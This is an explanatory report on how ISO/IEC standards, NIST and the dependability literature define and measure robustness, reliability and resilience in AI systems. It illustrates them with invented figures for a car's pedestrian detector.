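# Robustness of AI systems: maintained performance under varied conditions, and what it means for people's safety

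## What does it mean to call an AI system robust?

Robustness is an AI system's ability to maintain its performance when conditions vary. A pedestrian detector, the software that searches a car's camera images for people in or near the road, has to work in rain as well as in sunshine. Suppose, with invented figures, that it finds 97 of every 100 pedestrians on a dry afternoon. Engineers would call it robust to rain if it still found 96 in heavy rain, but not if it found only 70.

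The share of pedestrians found is one measure of the detector's performance, meaning how well it does its intended task. Another is how often it raises false alarms, which can make a car brake for shadows. Rain is a perturbation, a specified change in inputs or conditions against which engineers judge robustness. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which sets out a method for building safety arguments about autonomous systems, gives dust on the lens as another example. Its method requires engineers to decide first which circumstances call for robustness and how much is enough. The second decision amounts to setting a tolerance threshold, the largest loss of performance that still counts as robust. If the threshold is a loss of two pedestrians in a hundred, the detector passes if it finds 96 in the rain and fails if it finds 94.

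An AI system's intended domain is the set of inputs and conditions it is meant for. For a pedestrian detector, this might be German city streets by day and night, with rain but no snow. *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), uses this domain to distinguish two kinds of robustness. In-domain robustness concerns rare or difficult conditions inside the domain, such as a person half hidden by an umbrella at dusk. Out-of-distribution robustness concerns conditions outside it, such as snow, as well as familiar conditions in unfamiliar proportions, as when a fleet drives mostly at night although its designers assumed an even split between day and night.

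The drafters' example is a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Its domain includes unusual words, such as English technical terms adopted into German, but not Austrian German. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers shows users what to expect if they try it with Austrian German, but does not mean that anyone designed it for that use.

### The passage in TR 24028

ISO and IEC write AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. In 2020 they published ISO/IEC TR 24028, a survey of what makes AI systems trustworthy. The Bureau of Indian Standards later adopted it unchanged as *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Clause 9.7 has a single paragraph on robustness.

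According to the report, people often use "robustness" to mean a system's "ultimate ability" to keep its level of performance "under any circumstances including external interference or harsh environmental conditions". For the detector, interference could be the glare of oncoming headlights, and a harsh environment could be a camera housing in August heat. This describes how people use the word more than it defines it. Robustness is not among the 48 terms in the report's vocabulary, although safety and reliability are.

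The drafters then claim that robustness "encompasses resilience, reliability and potentially more attributes". Reliability means behaving consistently as intended, and resilience means recovering quickly after an incident. On this reading, a robust detector also behaves the same way from day to day and recovers quickly after its software crashes. The claim seems inconsistent with the start of the same clause, which lists robustness alongside reliability and resilience as attributes of a system's ability to do a task.

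The report relates all these attributes to "proper operation of a system as intended by its developers", so the developers' intention is the standard. It defines trustworthiness by a different standard, the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. The two standards can conflict. For example, a carmaker may intend a detector to work at up to 50 kilometres an hour, while a pedestrian who has never heard of that limit expects the car to stop even when it is going faster.

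The drafters write that proper operation "is directly related or leads to" the safety of a system's stakeholders "in a given environment/context". "Leads to" is a much stronger claim than "is directly related", because it is about cause and effect. The drafters introduce the sentence with "obviously" and offer no argument or reference for either claim. The example that follows is about generalisation instead. A robust machine-learning system, they write, can generalise to unknown inputs because it has not overfitted, or fitted itself too closely to its training data. To achieve this, they advise training on large datasets that include noisy data. Limiting the safety claim to a given environment or context also fits poorly with the phrase "any circumstances" a few lines earlier.

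### From correct function to a level of performance

Well before this, software engineers defined robustness as the degree to which a component or system works correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions around it. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* (2025), an entry in an online systems engineering reference, reproduces this definition from a 2010 vocabulary published jointly by ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE.

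That wording suits conventional software. A brake controller that receives an impossible wheel speed should reject the reading, and a tester can check whether it did. A detector trained on images will miss some people even in perfect weather, and TR 24028 notes that it can be hard to establish whether an AI system has passed an individual test. It makes more sense to ask such a system to maintain a level of performance than to be correct. But the newer definition is relative. A poor detector that finds 60 out of 100 pedestrians in both sunshine and rain is perfectly robust to rain under that definition, though few engineers would say that it functions correctly.

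*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier survey of machine-learning testing that started from a 1990 IEEE glossary and defined robustness as the difference between a system's correctness with and without perturbation. This definition is still based on correctness, but it compares correctness under two conditions.

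*Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, 2021) turned the 2020 phrase into a formal definition. It kept "any circumstances" but left out the examples of interference and harsh environments. According to a note, the report deals mainly with changes in input data, but the definition is broader so that it doesn't exclude hardware failure. If one of the detector's two cameras fails, the resulting loss of performance is therefore also a robustness issue.

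The definition became part of a full international standard with ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). Its wording is almost the same as in 2021, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, which lists the subcommittee's definitions side by side. Neither definition mentions safety or describes robustness as encompassing other properties. The developers' intention still appears elsewhere in the standard, which *Landscape of AI safety concerns* quotes as describing performance "as intended by the developers". According to Wang and colleagues, the 2021 draft of 22989 also described robustness as encompassing reliability.

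In July 2022, the same month 22989 was published, a different working group published ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), or TS 5723. It lists robustness, reliability, resilience and safety as separate characteristics of trustworthiness. The corresponding list in TR 24028 and 22989 includes safety but omits robustness, so the committees did not agree on whether robustness belongs on the list.

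The most interesting revision came in ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems. Its 2022 draft replaced "ability" with "degree", which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that robustness must be measurable. The later text, as the software-architecture site arc42 reproduces it, also replaces "performance" with "functional correctness". Both changes bring back something of the 2010 vocabulary, which had "degree" and correct function all along. What remains new is the idea of a level to maintain. (The same quality model places robustness under reliability, the reverse of the order in TR 24028.)

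| Document | What the system maintains | In the face of what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO, IEC and IEEE vocabulary, 2010, in SEBoK | Correct function | Invalid inputs or stressful conditions |
| TR 24028, 2020 | Level of performance | Any circumstances, including interference and harsh environments |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, 2021 | Level of performance | Any circumstances, with hardware failure not excluded |
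| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | Level of performance | Any circumstances |
| ISO/IEC 25059, in arc42 | Level of functional correctness | Any circumstances |
| ISO/IEC draft 24029-3, 2025 | Level of performance, meaning functional correctness | Any circumstances, inside and outside the intended domain |

The definition of robustness has kept the phrase "any circumstances" through every revision since 2020. Read literally, the phrase would rule out every system, since a camera covered in mud, for example, cannot detect anyone. The 2025 text treats it as a general goal involving several related properties and requires developers to specify the perturbations their system should withstand. In practice, that list determines what a claim of robustness covers.

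### What "performance" refers to

In 22989, performance is simply a "measurable result". A note extends it to the management of activities and organisations, so the term is far too wide to settle what a detector must maintain. It is also ambiguous between two professions. The note in ISO/IEC 25059 that arc42 reproduces explains that software engineers usually mean how fast and how efficiently a program runs, whereas people in AI mean how well a system does its tasks. Robustness concerns the AI sense. A detector that takes twice as long over each image in the rain has a problem with what the quality model calls performance efficiency, even if it still finds every pedestrian. (A late detection may of course be useless to the driver, in which case the developers should count it as a miss.)

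The 2025 ISO/IEC draft adopts the AI sense and distinguishes robustness from performance. Performance describes how well the system turns inputs into outputs in typical conditions, and robustness describes how well it keeps doing so in alternate, extreme or unwanted ones. A robustness figure therefore always depends on a performance figure and omits whatever that figure omits. If a carmaker measures only the share of pedestrians found, a detector that finds the same share in the rain will pass, even if it raises ten times as many false alarms.

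A system can maintain its performance while changing its output. The draft uses a separate term, stability, for output that stays the same under specified perturbations. Engineers want stability in the detector, because rain should not change where it locates a person. But a system that also chooses the car's speed should choose a lower one on a wet road, so keeping the same speed would be a mistake.

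### What force the documents have

ISO and IEC publish both technical reports and international standards. TR 24028 is a technical report, which surveys a subject to inform readers. It expressly leaves levels of trustworthiness out of its scope, so no company can pass or fail it. An international standard can set requirements, marked with the word "shall", or define terms that other standards use, as 22989 does. Companies choose whether to follow an international standard.

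The European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 22989 unchanged in June 2023. The resulting European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), lists 34 countries whose standards organisations had to give it national status and withdraw conflicting national standards by December 2023. The obligation applies only to those organisations, so carmakers remain free to ignore the standard.

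A harmonised standard goes further. Once this kind of European standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to conform to the law it supports. It needs to be concrete enough to check a product against. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a critique of robustness standards under the EU's AI Act, questions whether the draft 24029-3 could supply that detail for every setting, and notes that it covers only neural networks. By contrast, the sentence about safety in TR 24028 has no requirement behind it and no legal effect. It is an assumption that readers may naturally carry over into documents that do have legal force.

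### The vocabulary of safety

Examining the assumption also requires definitions of harm, hazard and safety. TR 24028 takes most of these from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on how to deal with safety in standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car moving towards someone it has not detected. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A safe car can therefore still carry some risk, and someone has to decide how much risk people should tolerate.

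The definition of "risk" comes from a different source, the general risk-management standard ISO 31000, where it means the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". A note adds that the effect can be positive. Combined with the definition of safety, this would make a carmaker's badly missed sales target a failure of safety. Safety engineers normally use "risk" more narrowly, to mean the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, and the definition of safety makes sense only with that meaning.

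ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 lists a definition of safety from a technical report on testing AI: the expectation that a system will not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". The definition of robustness, as written, is not limited to defined conditions.

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. Clause 9.9 of TR 24028 describes how engineers can provide for it with dedicated functions, such as one that monitors the AI's decisions and brings the system into a defined state when it detects problematic behaviour. In the car, a separate radar unit might apply the brakes when something solid is close ahead, regardless of what the detector has found. The pedestrian's protection then comes from a component that does not rely on the detector's performance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that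 safety automatically follows from proper operation.

Stakeholders are people, groups or organisations that can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or believe they are affected. This includes the carmaker and the driver, as well as pedestrians, who have the most to lose even though they did not buy the car or agree to its limits.

The detector's robustness to rain is a comparison between its detection rates with and without rain. The pedestrian's safety depends on how likely the car is to hit her and how badly it would injure her. Those depend on the car's speed, its brakes and its driver's attention, as well as the detection rate. TR 24028 uses the word "obviously" to connect robustness to safety. The rest of this report examines whether maintained performance does make people safe.

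## How do robustness, reliability and resilience differ?

A pedestrian detector can crash during a drive, find fewer people when it rains, or take a long time to recover after a crash. Engineers measure these weaknesses separately and usually call the matching strengths reliability, robustness and resilience. TR 24028 treats robustness as encompassing the other two and links all three to people's safety, so the scope of its statement about safety depends on what reliability and resilience add.

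### Reliability: stated conditions and a stated time

Clause 9.7 of TR 24028, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, defines reliability as the ability of a system, or of something within it, to perform its required functions "under stated conditions for a specific period of time". A claim of reliability must therefore specify both the conditions and the period. If a carmaker calls a detector reliable without giving a period, nobody can check the claim, because almost any detector will work for ten seconds and none will work forever. Without stated conditions, the carmaker could base the claim on a test in a cool garage. The definition of robustness gives no period and refers to "any circumstances" instead of stated conditions.

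The vocabulary in TR 24028 also defines reliability more loosely, as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". This wording comes from the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27000, and ISO/IEC 22989 uses it too, according to the matrix of definitions from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. It omits the time period and the conditions, which a tester would have to specify before measuring reliability.

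Clause 9.7 also paraphrases its own definition of reliability in a way that changes the meaning. According to the paraphrase, a reliable AI system consistently produces the same outputs for the same inputs. This describes repeatability, which a detector has even if it misses the same man in a dark coat every time. ISO's *Quality models for AI systems*, a web page introducing a standard for AI quality, notes that AI systems do not always produce the same outputs for the same inputs and that their behaviour can evolve. Under the paraphrase, a detector that learned overnight to recognise dark coats would become less reliable, which can't be the intended meaning.

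### Resilience: recovery after an incident

TR 24028 and 22989 both define resilience as the ability of a system to "recover operational condition quickly following an incident", but neither specifies how quickly. TR 24028 adds that expectations for resilience differ from those for reliability, and that stakeholders may set them lower. For instance, they might accept a detector that restarts in a reduced mode, searching only the lane ahead for the first minute.

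Fault tolerance, which is easily confused with resilience, means continuing to operate while something inside the system has failed, possibly with reduced capabilities. A car that loses one of two cameras and carries on with the other is fault-tolerant, whereas a car whose detector fails and then recovers is resilient. Clause 9.8 of TR 24028 describes how engineers build in fault tolerance through redundancy, such as spare hardware, check bits that reveal corrupted data, or repeating a computation at a different time. It also recommends diversity. In the car, this could mean adding a radar, because low sun blinds two identical cameras at once.

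Some definitions of resilience also include preparation. In *System Resilience*, Brtis, Cureton and colleagues distinguish a "reactive" view, which covers only the response to trouble, from a "proactive" view, which also covers steps taken beforehand. Their entry appears in the same online systems engineering reference as the 2010 definition of robustness. They report that a working group of INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, wants the term to cover both. The 22989 definition is purely reactive. Much of the disagreement between standards comes from this choice, because a proactive definition of resilience includes withstanding bad conditions, which is very close to robustness.

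### Three numbers for one detector

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a detector crashes once every 1,000 hours of driving on average. It finds 95 of every 100 pedestrians in dry weather and 91 in heavy rain. It recovers from a crash in four minutes.

The 1,000 hours measure reliability. If a crash is equally likely in every hour, the chance of driving for *t* hours without one is

R(t) = e^(−t/1,000)

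The formula gives a chance of e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of running for 100 hours without a crash. For 1,000 hours the chance is only 37%, so a system that crashes once in 1,000 hours on average will more likely than not crash within that time. The formula fails if crashes become more likely as a drive goes on, for example because the software slowly fills up its memory.

The fall from 95 to 91 measures the detector's robustness to heavy rain. The detector fails if the largest acceptable drop is two pedestrians in a hundred, but passes if it is five. The result can sound mild when reported as a drop of four percentage points in the detection rate, or alarming when reported as an 80% rise in the number of people missed, from five in a hundred to nine.

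The four minutes the detector takes to recover are a measure of resilience. Brtis and colleagues list recovery time among the commonly used metrics, and the maximum length and depth of an outage among further candidates. The same recovery time can involve different risks, depending on what the car does in the meantime. If it pulls over as soon as the detector crashes, the passengers are late. If it drives on at 50 kilometres an hour, it covers 3.3 kilometres before the detector recovers, and pedestrians along the way depend on the driver alone to see them.

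Any of these numbers can be good while the others are bad. A detector running on well-proven hardware might crash once in 100,000 hours, but find only half the pedestrians in rain and stay down after a crash until a mechanic reinstalls the software. Another might miss only one pedestrian in a hundred because of rain, but crash every ten hours on average and take an hour to restart. Its chance of running 100 hours without a crash would be about 1 in 22,000. A third might also crash every ten hours and find only half the pedestrians in rain, but be running again within two seconds of each crash.

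Reliability and resilience together determine availability, the share of time the detector is working. One crash in 1,000 hours with a four-minute restart means an availability of 99.993%, or about 35 minutes of outage a year if the detector ran day and night. A detector that crashed twice as often and restarted in two minutes would have practically the same availability, but it would be less reliable, with an 82% chance of running for 100 hours without a crash.

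Suppose cars with this detector pass 100,000 pedestrians, one in ten of them in heavy rain, and keep driving while the detector restarts. At its dry-weather rate, the detector would miss 5,000 people. Rain would add 400 misses, and detector crashes would add about six. Almost all the misses would then come from the detector's ordinary performance, which robustness, reliability and resilience do not describe. The crashes still matter because each one leaves the detector unable to detect anyone for four minutes, and an attentive driver may not realise it is off.

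### The dependability taxonomy

Computer engineers had arranged these properties long before the AI standards. In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published a vocabulary that had grown out of a committee formed in 1980. At the top stands dependability, the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. Below it are five attributes, side by side:

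- availability, or readiness for correct service
- reliability, or continuity of correct service
- safety, or the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment
- integrity, or the absence of improper alterations to the system
- maintainability, or the ability to undergo repairs and modifications

None of the five properties implies another. An unreliable system can be safe, for example. A car that comes to a controlled stop whenever its detector crashes may strand its passengers every week without hurting anybody.

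The taxonomy also distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault, such as a programming mistake, can cause an error, which is a wrong internal state. For example, a car's software may record a person as on the pavement when they are in the road. The error becomes a failure only if it affects what the system does, for instance if the car does not brake. Many errors have no such effect. An outage is the time during which the service is incorrect or absent, and a restoration is the end of the outage. The four-minute restart is therefore an outage followed by a restoration. The taxonomy has no separate attribute for recovery, but the length of the restart affects availability.

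Avižienis and colleagues judge whether a service is correct first against its specification. If the specification requires a learned detector to find 95 of 100 pedestrians, a single miss is not a failure. If every miss counted as a failure, a detector that misses five in a hundred would fail constantly, and the figure of one failure in 1,000 hours would make no sense. Whether finding 91 in heavy rain is a failure then depends on whether the specification mentions rain. However, they also count a service as failing when the specification describes the system's function inadequately, so a carmaker could not avoid a failure by leaving rain out of the specification.

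Laprie's later slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, added robustness and resilience to the scheme. Robustness is the persistence of dependability despite faults from outside the system, such as mud on a lens. Resilience is the persistence of dependability despite functional, environmental or technological changes, whether or not designers foresaw them. These changes can take seconds or years. Electric scooters spreading through a city would be one such change for a pedestrian detector. This definition of resilience does not mention speedy recovery.

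Laprie also complained that "resilient" had become a buzzword, mostly used in place of "fault-tolerant". He quoted one exception, a 1985 book edited by Tom Anderson, which named dependability and robustness as the two key attributes of resilient computing. The book calls a system robust if it can still deliver service in conditions "beyond its normal domain of operation", which is roughly what the 2025 ISO/IEC draft calls out-of-distribution robustness. The book also treats robustness as part of resilience, while TR 24028, 35 years later, does the reverse.

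### Four newer arrangements

#### TR 24028: robustness on the outside

Taken literally, "any circumstances" supports the claim that robustness encompasses reliability, because a system that maintained its performance under any circumstances would also maintain it under the stated conditions and for the stated time. The case that robustness encompasses resilience is weaker, because a system that never lost performance would never need to recover it.

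Engineers have to replace "any circumstances" with a list of perturbations, and the argument then fails even for reliability. An afternoon of tests in artificial rain measures the detector's drop in performance from 95 to 91, but doesn't show whether it will run for 100 hours.

#### ISO/IEC 25059: robustness inside reliability

The quality model in ISO/IEC 25059 classes robustness as a sub-characteristic of reliability. This also makes sense on one reading, because if the stated conditions include heavy rain, then detecting enough pedestrians in heavy rain is part of being reliable. The two arrangements differ mainly in who sets the conditions and how broad they are.

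Clause 5.5 of ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2022), a draft of the first edition, calls robustness "a new sub-characteristic of reliability". A few lines later it lists "harsh environmental conditions encompassing generalization, resilience, reliability" among the circumstances a robust system must cope with. This is circular, because robustness is defined as part of reliability and then described as involving it. The phrase looks like a remnant of the 2020 paragraph in TR 24028. The draft does soften that paragraph's claim about safety, calling proper operation "important for" the safety of stakeholders and dropping the word "obviously".

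National standards bodies voted on a draft second edition between December 2025 and March 2026, and arc42 now lists a final draft as the replacement for the 2023 edition. The version they voted on, CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), still places robustness under reliability, alongside faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. Resilience is not on that list, but recoverability covers most of what 22989 means by the term. "Fail safe" appears under a separate characteristic, safety.

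#### NIST: side by side

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 to help organisations deal with the risks of AI. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) puts both reliability and robustness under the heading "valid and reliable", and treats neither as part of the other. Reliability is a goal for the conditions of expected use over a given period, possibly the system's whole lifetime. Robustness is a goal for a broad set of conditions, including uses that nobody anticipated. Both definitions come from the technical specification TS 5723, which defines robustness as keeping up performance under "a variety of circumstances". This is a much weaker requirement than "any circumstances", and a real system could meet it.

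The chapter discusses resilience elsewhere, alongside security, and gives it two meanings. In one paragraph, systems are resilient if they can withstand unexpected events or changes, or if they can keep their functions and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". In the next, resilience is the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. A detector that works steadily through a cloudburst is resilient in the first sense, but its performance doesn't show whether it could recover from a failure. NIST is revising the framework, so these definitions may change.

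#### ISO/IEC 9837: resilience on the outside

A different subcommittee, responsible for software and systems engineering, published ISO/IEC 9837 in June 2026. The standard covers all human-made systems, with or without AI. The British edition, BSI's *Systems resilience concepts* (2026), defines resilience as the "ability to provide required capability in the face of adversity". Adversity is anything that can degrade that capability, directly or indirectly, such as rain, mud, a crashed program or a sticker put on a road sign to mislead the system.

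The earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Systems resilience concepts* (2024), gives resilience three objectives: avoiding adversity, withstanding it and recovering from it. It lists robustness as one of fourteen means of achieving them, alongside graceful degradation and situational awareness. It defines robustness in terms of correct function, almost as software engineers did in 2010.

This definition of resilience covers almost everything that robustness does, but two differences remain. The first is the level of performance required. According to a note in the 2026 standard, the capability required under adversity can differ from that required in normal operation. Suppose that in a cloudburst a car is required only to drive at 10 kilometres an hour and detect people close ahead. A car that does so is resilient, but it is not robust when measured against its dry-weather level, because its detector's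 performance has dropped.

The other difference is that robustness is relative to the system's own performance in other conditions, whereas resilience is relative to a requirement. The poor detector that finds 60 of 100 pedestrians in any weather is robust to rain, but if the requirement is 90, it isn't resilient. So neither robustness in the SC 42 sense nor resilience fully includes the other.

| Document | Robustness | Recovery | Safe stopping |
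| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TR 24028, 2020 | Encompasses reliability and resilience | Resilience, inside robustness | Clauses on hardware faults and functional safety |
| 25059, second-edition draft, in CEN | Part of reliability | Recoverability, also part of reliability | "Fail safe", part of safety |
| NIST, 2023 | Beside reliability | Resilience, paired with security | Graceful degradation under resilience, shutdown under safety |
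| 9837, 2024 draft, in ISO/IEC | One means to resilience | One of resilience's three objectives | "Safe state", a technique for resilience |

### What the arrangement changes in practice

How the standards classify these properties matters because companies use the lists to decide what to test. One stated purpose of 25059 is to check whether a set of quality requirements is complete, and a property without an entry is easy to forget. A committee might still see the classification as only a way of organizing terms, and the 2024 draft of 9837 disclaims any hierarchy when it compares resilience with other qualities.

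A carmaker's contract with a supplier might require only that the detector be "robust". A carmaker that has read TR 24028 could expect evidence from three tests. For robustness in the narrow sense, the supplier compares detection rates with and without rain. For reliability, it runs many detectors for thousands of hours and counts the crashes. For resilience, it crashes the software on purpose and times the restart. A supplier that has read 25059 could deliver only the rain test, because that document lists recoverability and availability separately from robustness. Each side could cite a published document. They could avoid the argument by stating in the contract how far detection rates may fall in specified weather, how many crashes are allowed over a set period, and how long a restart may take.

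Of the four arrangements, the one in 25059 is probably the most convenient for a tester, because it lists recovery and fault tolerance separately instead of leaving them to be inferred from a broader term. However, the list doesn't specify how fast a recovery must be. The 2024 draft of 9837 is better on this point because it has planners define an acceptable time to recovery and a minimum acceptable capability, and it provides for acceptance criteria in agreements with suppliers. Without such a limit, a tester cannot judge whether the detector's four minutes are a pass or a fail.

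NIST pairs resilience with security, so a company that assigns each NIST heading to a different team could leave resilience to its security specialists. They look for attackers, and the common concerns NIST names in that passage are adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered to fool a model), data poisoning and the theft of models or data. A crash on a hot afternoon involves no attacker, so that team might never test the restart.

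Safe stopping is the easiest thing to overlook. A robustness test measures how well the detector keeps finding pedestrians, so a car that pulls over in a cloudburst gets no credit for stopping. If the tester counts the time at the roadside as time without detections, the stop even lowers the score. Only the 9837 draft puts the safe stop under the same heading as robustness. Under 25059, an engineer could evaluate every part of reliability, including robustness, without finding out whether the car can stop safely.

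Even "safe state" has competing definitions. Brtis and colleagues describe it as a state that does not lead to an unacceptable loss of capability. The 2024 draft of 9837 defines it as a state that does not lead to "critical or catastrophic consequences", wording adapted from a standard for space systems. A car stopped at the roadside with its hazard lights on has lost its capability to drive. It may well be in a safe state under the draft's definition, but it meets Brtis and colleagues' description only if somebody decided in advance that losing the journey was acceptable.

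## How is robustness specified and measured?

Nobody can test a system under every condition that "any circumstances" covers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values, each with 256 possible settings, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. In the overview that opens its 24029 series on neural networks, ISO/IEC (2021) acknowledged that tests are unlikely to vary the inputs enough to guarantee anything about performance.

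Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proved that under plausible assumptions a classifier can withstand small changes to every possible input only if it always gives the same answer. Faster computers would not remove this limit. Suppose a camera takes a thousand photographs of a woman as she disappears behind a parked van, a few millimetres at a time. A working detector reports a person in the first photograph and nobody in the last, so its answer must change somewhere between two neighbouring photographs that look identical to a human. It could avoid this only by giving the same answer for all thousand photographs.

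This version of the proof assumes that a row of realistic images connects any two inputs, and that "small" means the same distance everywhere. Hornischer's main theorem drops the first assumption and reaches the same result from four principles about trustworthy behaviour. He considers two ways to avoid this result. Letting the guaranteed distance shrink for borderline images seems too weak to him, but replacing the guarantee with a probability seems promising. His theorems concern a system's individual answers, whereas the definition in the standards concerns its level of performance. A detector can keep finding 97 of 100 pedestrians while its answers change on a few borderline photographs. The result therefore rules out perfect stability, but not a claim that allows some failures.

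### What a claim of robustness has to specify

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, replace the open-ended phrase with four entries that a developer has to fill in:

- the target, which has to stay stable, such as the share of pedestrians found
- the modifier, which changes, such as the amount of rain
- the domain, meaning the changes that count, such as rain of up to 20 millimetres an hour
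- the tolerance, or how far the target may move, such as two pedestrians in a hundred

Let P₀ be performance in normal conditions, P(m) performance under a perturbation m, D the stated set of perturbations and τ the tolerance threshold. The system is robust if

P₀ − P(m) ≤ τ for every m in D

A robustness claim might require a detector that finds 97 of 100 pedestrians in dry weather to find at least 95 at every level of rain up to 20 millimetres an hour. The claim would not cover a cloudburst of 40 millimetres an hour, in which the detector may find all of the pedestrians or none of them.

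Freiesleben and Grote's own formula differs slightly because it measures the distance between the target's normal and altered values, so an improvement also counts as a departure. If a heat-sensing camera found five more people in a hundred on cold nights, it would exceed a two-point tolerance even though it had improved. For performance, the one-sided version above is closer to what engineers mean by "maintain". The two-sided version makes more sense for other targets that Freiesleben and Grote discuss, such as a model's individual predictions or the explanations that accompany them.

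The modifier can be something a camera sees, such as the weather, or any earlier step in building and using the system, including the choice of training data. For example, an engineer might ask whether a detector would do equally well if the company had trained it on a different sample of photographs. A detector could pass that test and still fail in rain, so a buyer learns little from the word "robust" alone.

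*Lost in Vagueness* condenses the scheme into two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The first is answered by choosing a performance metric, and the right choice depends on which errors matter. A video filter for children should let through as little harmful material as possible, even if it also blocks harmless films. A shop that looks for thieves may accept false alarms to miss fewer thieves.

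The paper compares two studies to show how much the second question matters. Both used convolutional neural networks, a common type of image-processing network, to detect disease in medical images. Both also used the same metric, which reflects how well a system separates ill patients from healthy ones. In the study of kidney cancer, the researchers attacked the network with six methods for altering images so as to mislead it, each at three strengths. In the study of tuberculosis, they trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. A network that withstood all six attacks might still fail on patients from another country, and the reverse is equally possible. (The paper uses the comparison to argue for domain-specific European standards.)

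### The worst case and the average

The formula requires the loss to stay within the threshold for *every* perturbation in the set. This is a worst-case requirement, and a single bad condition is enough to fail it. Many test reports give an average instead. Suppose the detector loses nothing in light rain, one pedestrian in a hundred in moderate or heavy rain, and nine in a cloudburst. If 80% of rainy driving takes place in light rain, 19% in moderate or heavy rain and 1% in a cloudburst, the average loss is

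0.80 × 0 + 0.19 × 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 0.28

With a threshold of two, the detector passes easily on average but fails in the worst case. The average is useful for estimating how many people the fleet will miss in a year, but much less useful for judging the risk to someone crossing the road in heavy rain.

The worst case also depends on whether the disturbance is the same for every photograph or chosen separately for each. Suppose a smear of dirt can sit in any of ten places on the lens, and each place makes the detector miss two more people in a hundred, a different two each time. If the smear stays in one place, the detector finds 95 people instead of 97, wherever that place is. If an attacker can choose the place separately for each photograph, the detector misses all 20 vulnerable people and finds only 77. The two-point drop is appropriate for ordinary wear, because nobody is choosing where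 the dirt lands. Adversarial robustness, which means withstanding inputs that somebody has altered to mislead the system, should be measured by the 20-point drop.

### Domains and thresholds

Developers have to know what a system is for before they can choose the set of perturbations. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, which covers statistical methods, requires them to document the intended domain and to state whether a test concerns in-domain or out-of-distribution robustness. Its example is a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Noise from a cheap microphone and someone talking in the background are in-domain problems. Outside the domain, testers might cover only Austrian speakers, add Swiss speakers, or try to cover every German-speaking community in the world.

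The same recogniser can also be outside its intended domain when only the mix of speakers changes. In another of the drafters' examples, the intended domain has equal numbers of men and women, but 80% of the actual speakers are men. Suppose, with invented figures, that the recogniser gets 90% of men's words right and 94% of women's. Its overall score falls from 92% to 90.8%, although it recognises each speaker's words as well as before. With 80% women, the score would instead rise to 93.2%. A change in the overall score may therefore come from the mix of users, so testers should check the score for each group before they attribute the change to the recogniser.

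A domain is easier to write down for some inputs than for others. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the part of the series on mathematical proof, requires a domain to consist of clearly defined attributes. In one example, about software that captures faces, the face has to measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, and detection typically needs more than 70% of it to be visible. A carmaker could write similar limits for pedestrians' height in the image and for how much of the body a parked car may hide. It would have more trouble with carnival costumes, which no short list of measurements describes.

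The draft of 24029-3 requires developers to set the tolerance threshold before the assessment and justify it in writing. Otherwise, a carmaker could measure a loss of four points and then decide that five is acceptable, which would make the test almost impossible to fail. The draft gives no numbers because the right limit depends on the task and its setting.

The rule lets developers who set no threshold when they first plan the system set one during development, based on its baseline performance. They may also adjust the definition of the domain at that stage. For example, a carmaker that finds that its system performs poorly in fog could keep the threshold and remove fog from the domain. That might be an honest decision, provided drivers learn about it.

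Several other requirements in the draft make a favourable result harder to arrange. Testers have to examine perturbations separately where they can, and then in meaningful combinations, because rain and dusk might each lower a detector's score by two points but together lower it by 12. If testers split the data into regions, they have to justify the split and compare each region with its own threshold. Once the system is in use, its operators have to repeat the assessment regularly with the original thresholds.

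None of this is binding yet. In June 2026 ISO/IEC still listed 24029-3 as under development and gave 28 April 2026 as the date voting on the draft closed.

### Measuring the drop

The most direct method is to measure performance under two conditions and compare the difference with the threshold. For example, a tester collects one set of images in normal conditions and another in rain, then runs the detector on both. The draft allows the two sets to differ in size and source, as long as the condition being tested is the main difference between them.

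That proviso is hard to meet. Photographs of rainy streets also tend to show darker skies, more umbrellas and more people in hoods, so the rain itself may explain little of a four-point drop. The draft proposes minimal pairs, which are two images that differ only in the condition being tested. For example, a fixed camera might photograph the same actors on the same crossing before and during a shower. Such pairs are expensive to produce, which is one reason testers often add the rain with software.

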